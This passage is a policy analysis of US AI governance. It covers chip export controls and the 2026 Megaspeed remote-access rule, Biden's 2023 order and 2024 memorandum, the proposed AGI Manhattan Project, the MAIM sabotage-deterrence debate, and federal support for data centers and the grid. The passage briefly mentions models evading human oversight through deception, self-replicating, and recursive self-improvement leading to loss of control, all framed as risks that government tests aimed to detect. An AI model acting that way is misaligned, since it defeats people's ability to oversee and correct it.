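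After the change of government, officials who doubted that AGI was imminent relaxed the controls. This is only weak evidence that beliefs about AGI mattered, because much else changed too. Lutnick linked resuming H20 sales to a deal in which China would supply rare-earth magnets, and the government stood to collect a share of the revenue. Nvidia's lobbying also mattered. In AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), former Commerce official Kate Koren describes Nvidia and Huang as "key drivers of the argument for selling chips to China as a strategy".

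The skeptics also kept many of the export controls they inherited, including the bans on selling China the best chips and the most advanced chipmaking equipment.

### Megaspeed and the rule of November 2026

For a year and a half, the administration left a large gap in the export controls. Chinese companies that couldn't import advanced chips could often rent time on them in other countries' data centers. Commerce had stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule without replacing it, and AsiaOne reports that this let billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips go to data centers that Chinese AI companies used.

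Megaspeed, a company based in Singapore, rented computing power in Southeast Asia to Chinese customers. US officials also suspected it of passing Nvidia chips into China itself. Singapore's government had investigated whether servers declared for Malaysia were sent on elsewhere, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Megaspeed denies breaking any law.

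In November 2026, Huang resigned from Nvidia after admitting to an affair with a former Megaspeed executive, whom the US government had identified as a suspected Chinese intelligence asset. The scandal quickly drew attention to why Megaspeed could still buy chips. On November 13, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that four departments and agencies had for months favored putting Megaspeed on the Entity List, which bars a company from buying American technology without a license (Lotz 2026, *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick*). "Commerce has the pen," he added.

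Inquisitr's *Scott Bessent blames Commerce for not blacklisting Megaspeed* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying that any leakage of chips gives China an advantage in the AI race. He also said Trump had made clear that China should get nothing better than an H100. The January rule allows for the H200, which is somewhat better, so either Bessent misspoke or he wanted a stricter policy than the published one.

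Three days later the government closed much of the gap. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), announced a rule "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen one of the bureau's rules come from anyone else.

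*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the rule. Since November 19, suppliers have needed a license to send advanced chips to any data center in the world that they know will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under US arms embargoes. The rule counts linked data centers together, so operators can't avoid the limit by splitting the work among several sites. Operators already serving such customers at that scale have 90 days to get a license. Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need a license unless the buyer is American.

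On November 23, Commerce moved to put Megaspeed and six other entities on the Entity List. Nvidia's board had reinstated Huang hours earlier, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026).

The scandal probably explains the rule's timing better than its content. Before the rule's release, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* described it as long expected and noted that it could help Commerce answer its critics. The House had already passed a bill with the same purpose. The missing step was a decision to accept the diplomatic consequences, and Trump described the dispute between his secretaries in those terms, saying that one "wants to be friendly with China" and the other wants "a blowup". He considered both views acceptable. He made the remark as he left for Asia, where he was due to meet Xi Jinping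 that week.

AGI hardly appears in any of this. The bureau's announcement refers to "super intelligence (SI) chips", but by then the government was using "super intelligence" to mean AI of every kind. The bureau's stated reason was that Chinese companies were getting around existing limits.

The details of the rule also suggest a broader aim than keeping China from AGI. Twelve million TPP is only about 760 H100s, which would need around ten years to perform 10^26 operations at 40% of their top speed. A limit meant only to stop the largest training runs could have been far higher, although a low one does make evasion harder. The exemption for recommendation systems used by online shops and social networks is more suggestive. Commerce said these systems don't pose the same threat to national security, so it cared about how Chinese companies used the chips, not just how many they had. But that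 concern covers military AI, hacking tools and ordinary chatbots as well as AGI.

The clearest sign is that the rule abolished the export control on model weights when it formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule. Officials who expected a company to build AGI soon would have had good reason to keep that control or replace it with a better one, because a finished model is worth more than the chips that trained it. The repeal may have made little practical difference, since nobody was enforcing the control and companies have their own reasons to guard their weights, but it ended the only export control written specifically for the most powerful AI models, in the same document that made it harder for China to rent 760 American chips.

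## Biden's executive order of 2023 and security memorandum of 2024

The chip controls dealt with China's AI. President Biden addressed American AI in two long documents, Executive Order 14110, signed on October 30, 2023, and a national security memorandum, signed on October 24, 2024. Ben Buchanan, who came to believe that AGI was near, worked on the memorandum. Neither document needed a vote in Congress, though officials still needed a basis in existing law and the agreement of other agencies. The two documents are the clearest record of what officials who took imminent AGI seriously did when they could write the policy themselves.

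### The duty to report large training runs

Much of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), concerns familiar subjects such as workers, consumers, privacy and civil rights. Its most demanding provisions apply to "dual-use foundation models", which are general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's three examples of such tasks are helping non-experts make biological weapons, automated hacking, and "evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". The third is close to what researchers mean by loss of control.

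Biden gave the Commerce Department 90 days to make companies report on such models. Any company that was developing one, or showed an intention to, had to tell the government about:

- training runs under way or planned, and how it protected them against sophisticated attackers
- who held the model's weights, and how it guarded them
- the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately look for a model's flaws and dangerous abilities, and what the company had done in response

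The National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, was supposed to write guidance on these tests. Until it did, companies that had tested their models for certain dangers, including biological weapons, software exploits and the ability to self-copy, had to share the results.

The order set a temporary threshold of 10^26 operations, which Commerce could change. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, presumably because a fairly small model of that kind could be dangerous. Owners of computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s working on 16-bit numbers, also had to report the clusters' location and computing power. Very few companies could afford such a cluster, which would reach 10^26 operations in about 29 days at 40% of its top speed.

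Biden based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents power over industry for national defense, including the power to collect information. The act was a reasonable basis for requiring companies to disclose information, but a much weaker one for forbidding them to train or release a model. The lack of such a ban is therefore poor evidence of what officials wanted.

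Biden used a different law, on economic emergencies, to tell the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The rules were aimed at foreign hackers, but they could also have revealed Chinese training runs on American chips.

The order's reporting provisions required companies to give the government information but set no safety limits. A company could report alarming results and still release the model. O'Sullivan's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* is therefore wrong to say that companies had to demonstrate that their models stayed within specified safety limits.

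### What the memorandum ordered

The 2023 order called for the memorandum, which runs to nearly 40 pages according to CSIS's *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that a line in the memorandum's introduction about a paradigm shift within AI was meant for defense and intelligence officials who thought they had been doing AI since the 1980s. He wanted them to see that general-purpose models from private companies were new, and to adopt each new model for classified work quickly.

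The public text, reproduced in AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), never mentions AGI. It gives a guarded forecast that the causes of recent progress "show little sign of abating" and that AI "may continue to become more powerful and general-purpose". A classified annex deals partly with adversaries' use of AI.

Jake Sullivan presented the memorandum at the National Defense University, where he warned that if the United States didn't deploy AI faster, "we risk squandering our hard-earned lead," according to FedScoop. Biden ordered defense and intelligence agencies to hire more AI specialists and speed up the approval of AI systems for sensitive networks. A working group was to propose simpler buying rules so that companies new to government work could compete. The Pentagon announced its large contracts with frontier companies nine months later.

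The 2024 memorandum directed the White House chief of staff's office to streamline permits for AI infrastructure, including clean power plants, transmission lines and fiber-optic cables. Biden's data center order expanded that effort in January 2025. The memorandum also required agencies to consider large-scale AI when building their own computing facilities and to help bring in foreign experts in AI and chip design.

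The 2024 memorandum required intelligence officials to review whether the government was paying enough attention to foreign spying on AI developers, and to list the ways foreign actors could disrupt or compromise the AI supply chain. It also required the committee that reviews foreign investments to consider whether a deal would expose training techniques or other secrets of powerful AI. It did not require companies to protect their model weights.

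The 2024 memorandum gave the AI Safety Institute (AISI) 180 days to seek tests of at least two frontier models before their release. AISI was to check whether the models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, act maliciously on their own, or automate the development of other models with such abilities. That last test is the closest the memorandum comes to addressing an intelligence explosion. The National Security Agency and the Energy Department were to build classified tests for hacking and nuclear risks.

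AISI's testing depended on the companies' cooperation. If AISI found that a model could do significant harm, it was to tell the developer and recommend ways to reduce the risk, but it had no power to delay the release.

A companion framework to the memorandum restricted what national security agencies could do with AI. Arms Control Association's *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* lists three regulated categories, which are prohibited uses, high-impact uses and uses that affect federal personnel. Agencies could not use AI to violate constitutionally protected civil rights or to automate the deployment of nuclear weapons, according to Stars and Stripes (2024). Breaking Defense (2024) reports that people had to oversee AI assessments of asylum claims, and that agencies had to assess the risks and benefits of every AI system, including those already in use. Under the memorandum, agencies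 also had to create a waiver process for high-impact uses, so some of these safeguards could be waived.

### Counting the orders

The memorandum's three main parts contain 45 separately numbered orders, excluding four at the end about coordination and progress reports. The table sorts them by main effect, with the memorandum's section numbers in brackets.

| Main effect | Orders | Which ones |
|---|---|---|
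| Speeds up American AI | 18 | All nine on talent, computing and investment (3.1); nine on hiring, buying, approving and sharing AI in government (4.1) |
| Builds knowledge and readiness | 16 | All but one of those on testing, safety research and preparing for AI risks (3.3) |
| Restrains American AI | 6 | Four on risks from agencies' own AI (4.2); one tying their adoption policies to security rules (4.1); one on agencies' own biological and chemical models (3.3) |
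| Slows a rival | 3 | All three on foreign spying, supply chains and investment (3.2) |
| Sets up cooperation | 2 | A strategy for international norms (5); a study of developing AI with allies (4.1) |

The gap between the top two rows means little, because two of the 18 orders in the first row are economic studies, and moving them to the second row would reverse the ranking. The count also gives a study of the job market the same weight as a nuclear testing program, and it omits the classified annex, which may contain more orders directed at rivals.

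The third row is more informative because all six restraints apply to government agencies and none applies to a frontier company. The strategy for international norms was to include guidance on dealing with competitors, but cooperating with allies to develop AI could help the United States race as easily as it could encourage caution.

Most of the directives to speed things up, such as those to simplify procurement rules, would make sense even to someone who expected only steady improvement in AI. The tests for autonomous behavior and automated AI development, and the 2023 order's references to models that copy themselves or evade control, are the hardest parts to explain without some expectation of much more powerful AI. To the extent that belief in AGI shaped these documents, it seems to have led officials mainly to find out what the models could do.

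### Was every move about China?

Two days before Biden left office, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) gave a simpler explanation. Its reporters had interviewed Sullivan and spoken on background with what they called Biden's "high command". They wrote that officials were unusually blunt in private, and that the aim of each step was to stop China from "beating us to the AI punch." According to the reporters, the officials "basically said" that nothing else mattered. This is a paraphrase of several conversations and isn't attributed to Sullivan or any other named person.

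That March, Buchanan described to Ezra Klein a team preparing the government and society for what was coming. He gave the example of AISI, which was meant to put the next administration in a good position to manage the technology.

Both accounts come from interested parties. Officials about to hand over power to Trump had reason to sound tough on China, and Buchanan was defending an administration that had left AI companies mostly alone. People are often franker in private, which favors the Axios account. But the executive order and the memorandum are better evidence than either account, because they committed agencies to specific work.

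Axios's explanation is largely right for the export controls, its own example, but it fits the 2023 order less well. Making American companies report tests for self-replication does nothing to slow China and takes the companies some effort, so Biden could have left that requirement out if beating China had been all that mattered. The memorandum does call testing essential to "preserving United States AI leadership", so one could argue that safety was itself part of winning. But if every safety measure counts as racing for that reason, no policy could be evidence against the account.

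Sullivan's public remarks were also more mixed. He told Axios that he was no "AI doomer" but that the government had to manage the downside risks. He also said Trump should try to work with Xi Jinping on a global AI framework. In the Washington Examiner's *AI poses greatest geopolitical threat to US*, he said, "We have to stay ahead, and we have to shape the rules." The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes the Biden administration's wider China policy as competition with coexistence as a goal, adopted because officials thought neither country could defeat the other without catastrophic consequences.

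Buchanan's account is also incomplete, because "preparing the government" sounds cautious, but much of the preparation in the memorandum consisted of getting AI to soldiers and spies faster than rivals could. Castro (2024) welcomed the memorandum in *National Security Reminds Policymakers What Is at Stake for the United States* as proof that the administration took the danger of losing the AI race seriously. The documents support a mixture of the two accounts, in which officials wanted to stay ahead of China and to learn how dangerous the models were, and put almost no limits on the companies building them.

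### What Trump revoked, and what critics wanted instead

Trump revoked the 2023 order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. He did so with an order whose title includes the words "Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Three days later he signed another order, on "removing barriers" to American leadership in AI. The duty to report training runs lost its basis, but AISI survived. The Congressional Research Service also notes that some tasks in Trump's June 2026 order resemble those in the order he had revoked.

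Trump did not revoke the memorandum that day, but it left most of the work to him. When it appeared, the American Institute of Physics pointed out that most of its deadlines fell after Biden's departure. Only two of the fixed deadlines fell before then, both for setting up groups of officials. The 90-day deadlines came on January 22, two days after he left office. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that the memorandum had given intelligence agencies political backing to change, but that he and his colleagues had left government within three months. By late 2025 he did not know what had become of it.

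Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who advised Trump's transition team, was among the critics who found Biden's approach too restrictive. According to Axios, he called his discussions with the Biden administration "absolutely horrifying" and feared it would strangle startups by keeping AI in the hands of a few big companies. The reporting duty is poor evidence for this, since hardly any startup could afford a training run of 10^26 operations. But Andreessen had some reason to worry about later rules, because Commerce could lower the threshold and the order's definition of a dual-use model started at tens of billions of parameters, a size that much smaller companies could train.

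Other critics thought the government had done too little. Klein pressed Buchanan on why nearly everything had been voluntary if AGI was so close. Buchanan replied that the government had to understand what it was doing before it acted. The AI Now Institute criticizes "regulatory inaction" under both administrations, and argues that talk of a race to AGI gives governments an excuse to ignore the harm AI already does. O'Sullivan makes a related complaint about the 2023 order, which mentions labor and discrimination but applies its strongest requirements to future large models. Klein's question implies that officials who believed in imminent AGI should have acted more forcefully on that belief, whereas O'Sullivan thinks the belief already had too much influence on them.

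## The proposal for a Manhattan Project to build AGI

Biden's order and memorandum did not commit the government to building AGI. On November 19, 2024, less than four weeks after he signed the memorandum, a commission that advises Congress proposed that the government do so. The commission stated its purpose more explicitly than most policies do. Its top recommendation was for Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI.

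### What the commission asked for

Congress created the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2000 to report on what trade with China means for national security. The commission can recommend policies but not make them. All 12 members, from both parties, approved its *2024 Report to Congress*, which made 32 recommendations on subjects ranging from AI to cheap imported parcels.

One of the two tools the commission proposed was the authority and money to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. Congress usually provides money a year at a time, and a company may not want to build a huge data center for a customer whose funding might not be renewed.

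The other was a "DX rating", the higher of two priority levels that the government can give to orders it needs for national defense. A supplier generally has to fill DX orders before all others. If chips or electrical equipment were scarce, the AGI program would get them first. The Defense Production Act authorizes these ratings, and Biden had used the same law to make companies report large training runs.

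The original Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, was a secret Army program with government-owned plants. The commission wanted to pay private companies instead. Its recommendation included no budget and nothing about secrecy, safety tests or how to control the finished system.

The proposal also left its goal unclear. The commission defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than" humans in all cognitive domains, then added that they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The first half describes AGI as most people use the term, but the second is closer to superintelligence, so a program could meet the first standard years before the second.

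### The evidence that China was racing

The commission's evidence is in its technology chapter, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024). In 2017 China adopted a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. By one estimate, it put more than $150 billion of state-led investment into chips in the decade or so from 2014. It also aimed to increase its total computing power by about half between 2023 and 2025. These steps suggest that the government wants to be strong in AI, but none is specific to AGI.

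Much of the chapter describes China as behind. It cites an estimate that Chinese firms trailed by about five years in mass-producing the most advanced processors. The chairman of Alibaba thought Chinese companies were at least two years behind in AI. A government racing to AGI from behind would probably concentrate its scarce chips on a few developers, but in mid-2024 about 50 Chinese companies were developing AI models. The head of Baidu, one of the largest, complained that this wasted computing power.

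The journalist Garrison Lovely criticized the report on the day it appeared. Lovely found only a handful of references to AGI in its 793 pages, all in the recommendations. The 2017 plan's target for the size of China's AI industry was also roughly in line with market forecasts, which suggested a push for industrial growth more than an attempt to build world-changing AI. Lovely also pointed out technical mistakes, including references to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed. These mistakes matter less than the missing evidence about China's intentions, since the report could misname a product and still be right about those intentions.

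Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the head of the software company Palantir, had told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI" and that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the balance of power. The second claim gives a reason to want AGI first but doesn't show that China was trying to get it. Helberg did not respond to Lovely's request for comment. The commissioners received classified briefings and could put what they learned in a classified annex, so they may have had evidence they couldn't publish.

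Later work by the commission's staff gives the claim little support. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) distinguishes AGI from the "general AI" that China pursues, which is aimed at industry and wide adoption. Luong leaves open whether China prefers this approach or has settled for it for lack of chips.

The chapter makes much the same case for leading in quantum technology, biotechnology and batteries as for AI. The commissioners seem to have added AGI to an existing argument for outcompeting China, rather than starting from a forecast of when AGI would arrive.

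### The counterproposal: deterrence by sabotage

In March 2025, three people with close ties to the AI industry argued against an AGI Manhattan Project in the paper *Superintelligence Strategy*: Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former head of Google), and Alexandr Wang (then head of Scale AI). They warned that such a project could backfire (Fortune, 2025). They agreed with supporters of racing that a country with sole control of superintelligence might dominate all others, but they thought its rivals would, for that reason, not wait for it to succeed.

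A simple game shows how this changes the argument. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present the racing view as a prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | US 3, China 3 | US 0, China 4 |
| **US races** | US 4, China 0 | US 2, China 2 |

The United States and China each score higher by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and score 2 each, although each would have scored 3 if both had held back.

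*Superintelligence Strategy* in effect disputes the payoff of 4 for racing alone. It argues that a country that raced alone would face sabotage, ranging from covert hacking that spoils its training runs to missile strikes on its data centers. If that threat lowers the payoff below 3, which is what each country gets when both hold back, then a country whose rival holds back does best by holding back too. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the situation between the AI powers.

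The Army could hide much of its bomb program in the 1940s, but an AGI project would be easier to find. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out that the data centers are too large and hot to bury easily. They also describe most AI companies' security as remarkably lax. They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI does AI research without human involvement, because it could produce both a decisive lead and a loss of control.

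### Would it work?

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that superintelligence would bring world domination, because progress may be gradual enough for rivals to keep up, a rival could steal the leader's model, and nuclear forces may survive an AI-assisted attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that an intelligence explosion could make even a short lead decisive. If Wildeford and Delaney are right, China has less reason to sabotage an American project, and the United States has less reason to start one.

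Deterrence also requires rivals to notice a dangerous project in time. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary in a magazine that Hendrycks edits, argues that detection is harder than the proposal assumes. AI research has no event as unmistakable as a missile launch. Wildeford and Delaney worry that a country could advance in steps too small to justify an attack.

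Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion is a usable red line, and that a threat can work even if its red line is imprecise. For example, American generals have said they might respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be. Another critic, David Abecassis, thinks a recursion could be over in days or weeks, before anyone could react. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections have it lasting months to years.

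Even a slow recursion might have no clear beginning. Rendall and colleagues suggest that its early stages may already be visible in the work of coding agents at AI companies. If people hand research over to AI gradually, a foreign intelligence agency would struggle to tell when they had handed over all of it.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raise a more basic problem in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. A country loses its AI program whether the program is abandoned or sabotaged, so it has little reason to stop when continuing at least offers a chance of success.

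The game makes their point easier to see. Suppose sabotage works four times out of five and simply returns the racing country to the 3 it would have had by holding back. Racing alone is then worth 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 4 = 3.2, which is still more than 3. To deter the country, successful sabotage would have to leave it with less than 2.75, so it must do some harm beyond stopping the program. (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend their numbers only as a ranking, so these figures are purely illustrative.)

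Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat puts a country determined to race at a disadvantage even if nobody carries it out. The country would have to spend heavily to protect its data centers, leaving less for research, and its rivals would see the fortifications as proof of hostile intent and might escalate further.

But escalation is dangerous for the saboteur too. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a cyberattack on an American AI project might draw a nuclear response. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. If American leaders expected this, they would not take a threat of sabotage very seriously.

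These objections cast doubt on whether deterrence would be stable, but they don't make a Manhattan Project look safer. Hendrycks and Khoja seem right to argue that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. China might fail to stop an openly declared American bid for AGI, but its attempt could still start a war.

### What the government did instead

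According to the latest public accounts, Congress had not created the commission's program, and Rendall and colleagues still described it only as a recommendation in October 2026. But Energy Secretary Chris Wright had used the name by early March 2025, when he announced the start of a new Manhattan Project on AI in front of a supercomputer site with OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman.

On November 24, 2025, Trump launched the Genesis Mission under Wright's Department of Energy. His order calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project" (Federal Register, 2025). *Trump Administration Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Boost Science through AI* (McKenzie, 2025) reports that members of the administration also compared its scale to that of the Apollo program.

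| | Manhattan Project | Commission's proposal | Genesis Mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Build an atomic bomb | Acquire AGI | Speed up science with AI |
| Led by | The Army | Not specified | The Energy Department |
| Money | About $2 billion, or more than $30 billion today | No figure | No figure at launch |

The Genesis Mission differs from the proposed Manhattan Project most in its aims. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025) set the goal of doubling the productivity and impact of American research. Morrison Foerster's *Executive Order Establishes "Genesis Mission" to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* describes the main product as an AI platform that combines federal computing resources. Someone who thought AGI was decades away could support both the goal and the platform.

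The order refers to winning a race for AI, so the mission fits a racing policy, but it is a poor substitute for a program to acquire AGI. Comparing its scale to the Manhattan Project's is also hard to justify, because an executive order cannot appropriate money. Wright's department had its own reason to like the comparison, since it and its laboratories grew partly out of that project.

### Private companies were already building it

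A unanimous, bipartisan commission told Congress to race, and Congress did not create the program. This is weak evidence that belief in imminent AGI had little effect, because Congress can ignore an advisory commission without consequence, and private companies were already doing much of what the commission wanted. The *Memorandum for President Trump on the Defense Transition*, from SCSP, a think tank that Schmidt founded, observed that private companies were developing all the frontier models.

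The companies also had plenty of money. Luong cites an estimate that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google spent at least $350 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025. That is roughly ten times the cost of the Manhattan Project in today's money, although the economy is much larger now and many of the data centers serve ordinary customers. Still, a senator who wanted to beat China could reasonably conclude that the companies needed electricity and building permits more than additional funding, and the government did help them with both.

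So the proposal's failure is weak evidence against a desire to race, and somewhat better evidence that few people in power fully accepted the idea of a decisive strategic advantage. The original Manhattan Project gave the government secrecy and control as well as a bomb. Officials who expected one AI system to decide who dominated the world would have had strong reasons to want secrecy and control, however much the companies were spending. Some may have held back because they disliked the idea of a government takeover or thought it would slow the companies down. But the commission, which called for a race to AGI, didn't ask for secrecy or control either.

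## Federal backing for data centers and electricity supply

By the end of 2024, the leading AI companies could raise money for data centers faster than they could find electricity to run them. An H100 chip uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for the server and cooling, so a cluster of 100,000 needs about 140 megawatts. Companies were already planning sites ten times that size. One gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) can power about 750,000 homes, according to ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026).

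A developer can build a data center in about two years, but large power plants and transmission lines usually take longer. Before connecting a very large customer, the grid operator also has to study whether its lines and the available power plants can meet the added demand. American electricity demand had hardly grown for about 15 years, so the industry was out of practice at expanding quickly.

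The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) claims that American energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China rapidly built out its grid. US generating capacity has in fact roughly doubled since the late 1970s, though the contrast with China is fair. Trump promised in July 2025 that the country would build as much new capacity as China that year, according to E&E News' *Trump's AI plan meets a stressed American electric grid*. China had added more than 400 gigawatts in 2024, while American developers were planning a little over 60 for 2025.

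Washington can help in several ways:

- It can lease federal land, some of which already has large transmission lines.
- It can shorten environmental reviews. The National Environmental Policy Act makes agencies study the effects of major federal actions. A data center on private land often needs no such study, so moving it to federal land can add a review.
- It can change the rules for connecting to the grid. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees interstate transmission, but states control most local service and decide where power plants go.
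- It can offer loans, loan guarantees, grants and tax breaks.
- It can use emergency powers. Trump declared a national energy emergency on his first day back in office, and in May 2025 the Energy Department used a separate emergency law to keep a Michigan coal plant open days before its planned closure.

### Biden's offer of land, with conditions

Biden signed Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), on January 14, 2025, six days before leaving office. It directed the Defense and Energy Departments each to look for at least three sites where private companies could build "frontier AI data centers", meaning data centers capable of training a model about as good as the best of its time. The departments were to pick the winning companies by June 30, 2025. Construction was to start by January 1, 2026, and the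 sites were to reach full capacity by the end of 2027.

The companies would own the data centers and pay all the costs, including a market rent. One of the most demanding of the many conditions they had to accept was to secure enough new clean power to match the data center's use hour by hour. Biden's condition ruled out the approach of many companies that claim to run on clean power, which match only their total use over a year and so can buy extra solar power at noon and burn gas at night.

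Companies also had to sign an agreement with the AI Safety Institute (AISI) on evaluating the national security risks and other significant risks of models they developed or ran at the site. This went further than the voluntary tests in Biden's 2024 memorandum. But AISI couldn't block a release, and a company that disliked the condition could build on private land. The two departments could also leave out any condition they thought conflicted with national defense or the public interest.

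### What Trump dropped

Biden's order was in force for six months before Trump revoked it on July 23, 2025, with Executive Order 14318. Trump released the AI Action Plan the same day. The plan aims for American "global dominance" in AI through faster innovation, more infrastructure, and diplomacy that spreads American technology and restricts China's access to it. It proposes about 90 actions, according to E&E News' *White House unveils sweeping AI action plan to remake grid*.

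The infrastructure chapter calls for lighter environmental review, data centers on federal land and more training for electricians. It also favors keeping old power plants open and more quickly connecting "dispatchable" plants, whose output operators can raise on demand, to the grid. Gas plants fit that description better than wind or solar farms. Elsewhere the plan proposes research on controlling AI systems, but it doesn't make data center permits depend on that research.

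*Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), the new order, runs four pages, compared with 21 for Biden's. It covers data centers that need more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI, along with the power equipment and chips they depend on. Such a project qualifies for help if it adds that much demand or protects national security, if its sponsor commits at least $500 million, or if one of four cabinet secretaries selects it.

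Trump told agencies to make more use of "categorical exclusions", which exempt whole types of project from detailed environmental review. He also told them to presume that federal aid covering less than half of a project's cost does not trigger any review.

The 100-megawatt threshold is not far below the power needs of the clusters that companies had to report under Biden's 2023 order. Companies with clusters that large could now seek federal loans from the Trump administration.

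| Biden's terms | Under Trump's order and plan |
|---|---|
| New clean power, matched hour by hour | Dropped |
| Agreement with AISI on evaluating models | Dropped; the plan favors evaluations with developers but doesn't tie them to leases |
| Security standards covering model weights | Dropped as a general lease term; the plan proposes standards for high-security government data centers |
| Disclosure of investors, and limits on risky ones | Dropped; the plan would keep adversaries' technology out of data centers |
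| Government access to models at market rates or better | Dropped |
| Spare computing power for startups | Dropped |
| A share of American-made chips, or a plan to use them | Dropped; the plan wants American computing products generally |
| Company pays all costs | Dropped |
| Preference for bidders with high labor standards | Dropped |
| Preference for bidders who protect other customers from higher bills | Dropped; Trump later issued a separate pledge on bills |

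Agencies can still write such terms into individual leases, but Trump's order doesn't require them to. Most of the lost terms concerned climate, labor or competition. The clearest loss for caution was the evaluation agreement, because it dealt with dangers from the models themselves. The rules on protecting model weights served both racing and caution.

### The federal sites

The search for sites continued after the change of president. In April 2025, while Biden's order was still in force, the Energy Department listed 16 possible sites and kept his target of having data centers running by the end of 2027. The department plans to turn part of a closed uranium enrichment plant in Paducah, Kentucky, into an AI campus, but that project now looks set to miss the 2027 target. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026)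 gives 2031 as the completion date.

The Paducah campus would use 1.8 gigawatts, enough for about 1.3 million H100 chips. NextEra Energy, a power company, plans to build 2 gigawatts of gas-fired generation and up to 2.6 gigawatts of battery storage for the campus. The investment firm Brookfield would develop and run the data center. When the department announced the project in July 2026, Kentucky's utility regulator still had to approve the power agreement.

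The department had announced a similar project in March at another former enrichment plant, near Portsmouth, Ohio. In July it chose the contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease at the Savannah River nuclear site in South Carolina. World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026) reports plans for 2 gigawatts of on-site generation there.

In October 2025 the department asked for proposals for Oak Ridge, Tennessee, an original Manhattan Project site, and one official said Oak Ridge would play a role in "Manhattan Project 2.0". Pounds reports in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* that by August 2026 the department was turning the proposals down, at least for the time being. A spokesman said it would concentrate on completing and signing the leases for Portsmouth and Paducah, which were still unfinished 19 months after Biden's order.

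### Rules for connecting to the grid

Grid rules affect far more data centers than federal land does. On October 23, 2025, the Energy Department told FERC to write rules for the "timely, orderly, and non-discriminatory" connection of large customers, according to Morgan Lewis' *FERC Presses Grid Operators on Data Center, Large Load Interconnections* (2026). The department wanted FERC to act by the end of April 2026.

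FERC acted on June 18, 2026, but did not write a national rule. Instead it ordered the six regional grid operators under its authority to justify their existing rules within 60 days or propose better ones. FERC asked them to consider, among other things:

- faster studies of new connections
- protection for other customers against paying for data centers' transmission lines
- rules for data centers built beside their own power plants
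- new kinds of service for customers who can cut their use when power is short

Grids need enough capacity for the few hours a year when demand is highest, so a data center that can switch to batteries in those hours may not have to wait for a new power plant.

Sorg and Paullin (2026), in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*, describe the orders as less than the administration wanted, though FERC put the operators on a "short leash". The orders were milder partly because FERC has to respect state authority. In October it rejected most of a plan from PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states, including Virginia and Ohio. The plan would have let PJM curtail power to large customers that had not brought matching new generation. Howland (2026), in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*, reports that FERC thought the plan intruded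 on state authority and seemed discriminatory.

The major grid operators filed new proposals on November 16. PJM proposed studying large customers and new power plants together in a one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). Much of the new system was still a proposal more than a year after the Energy Department's request.

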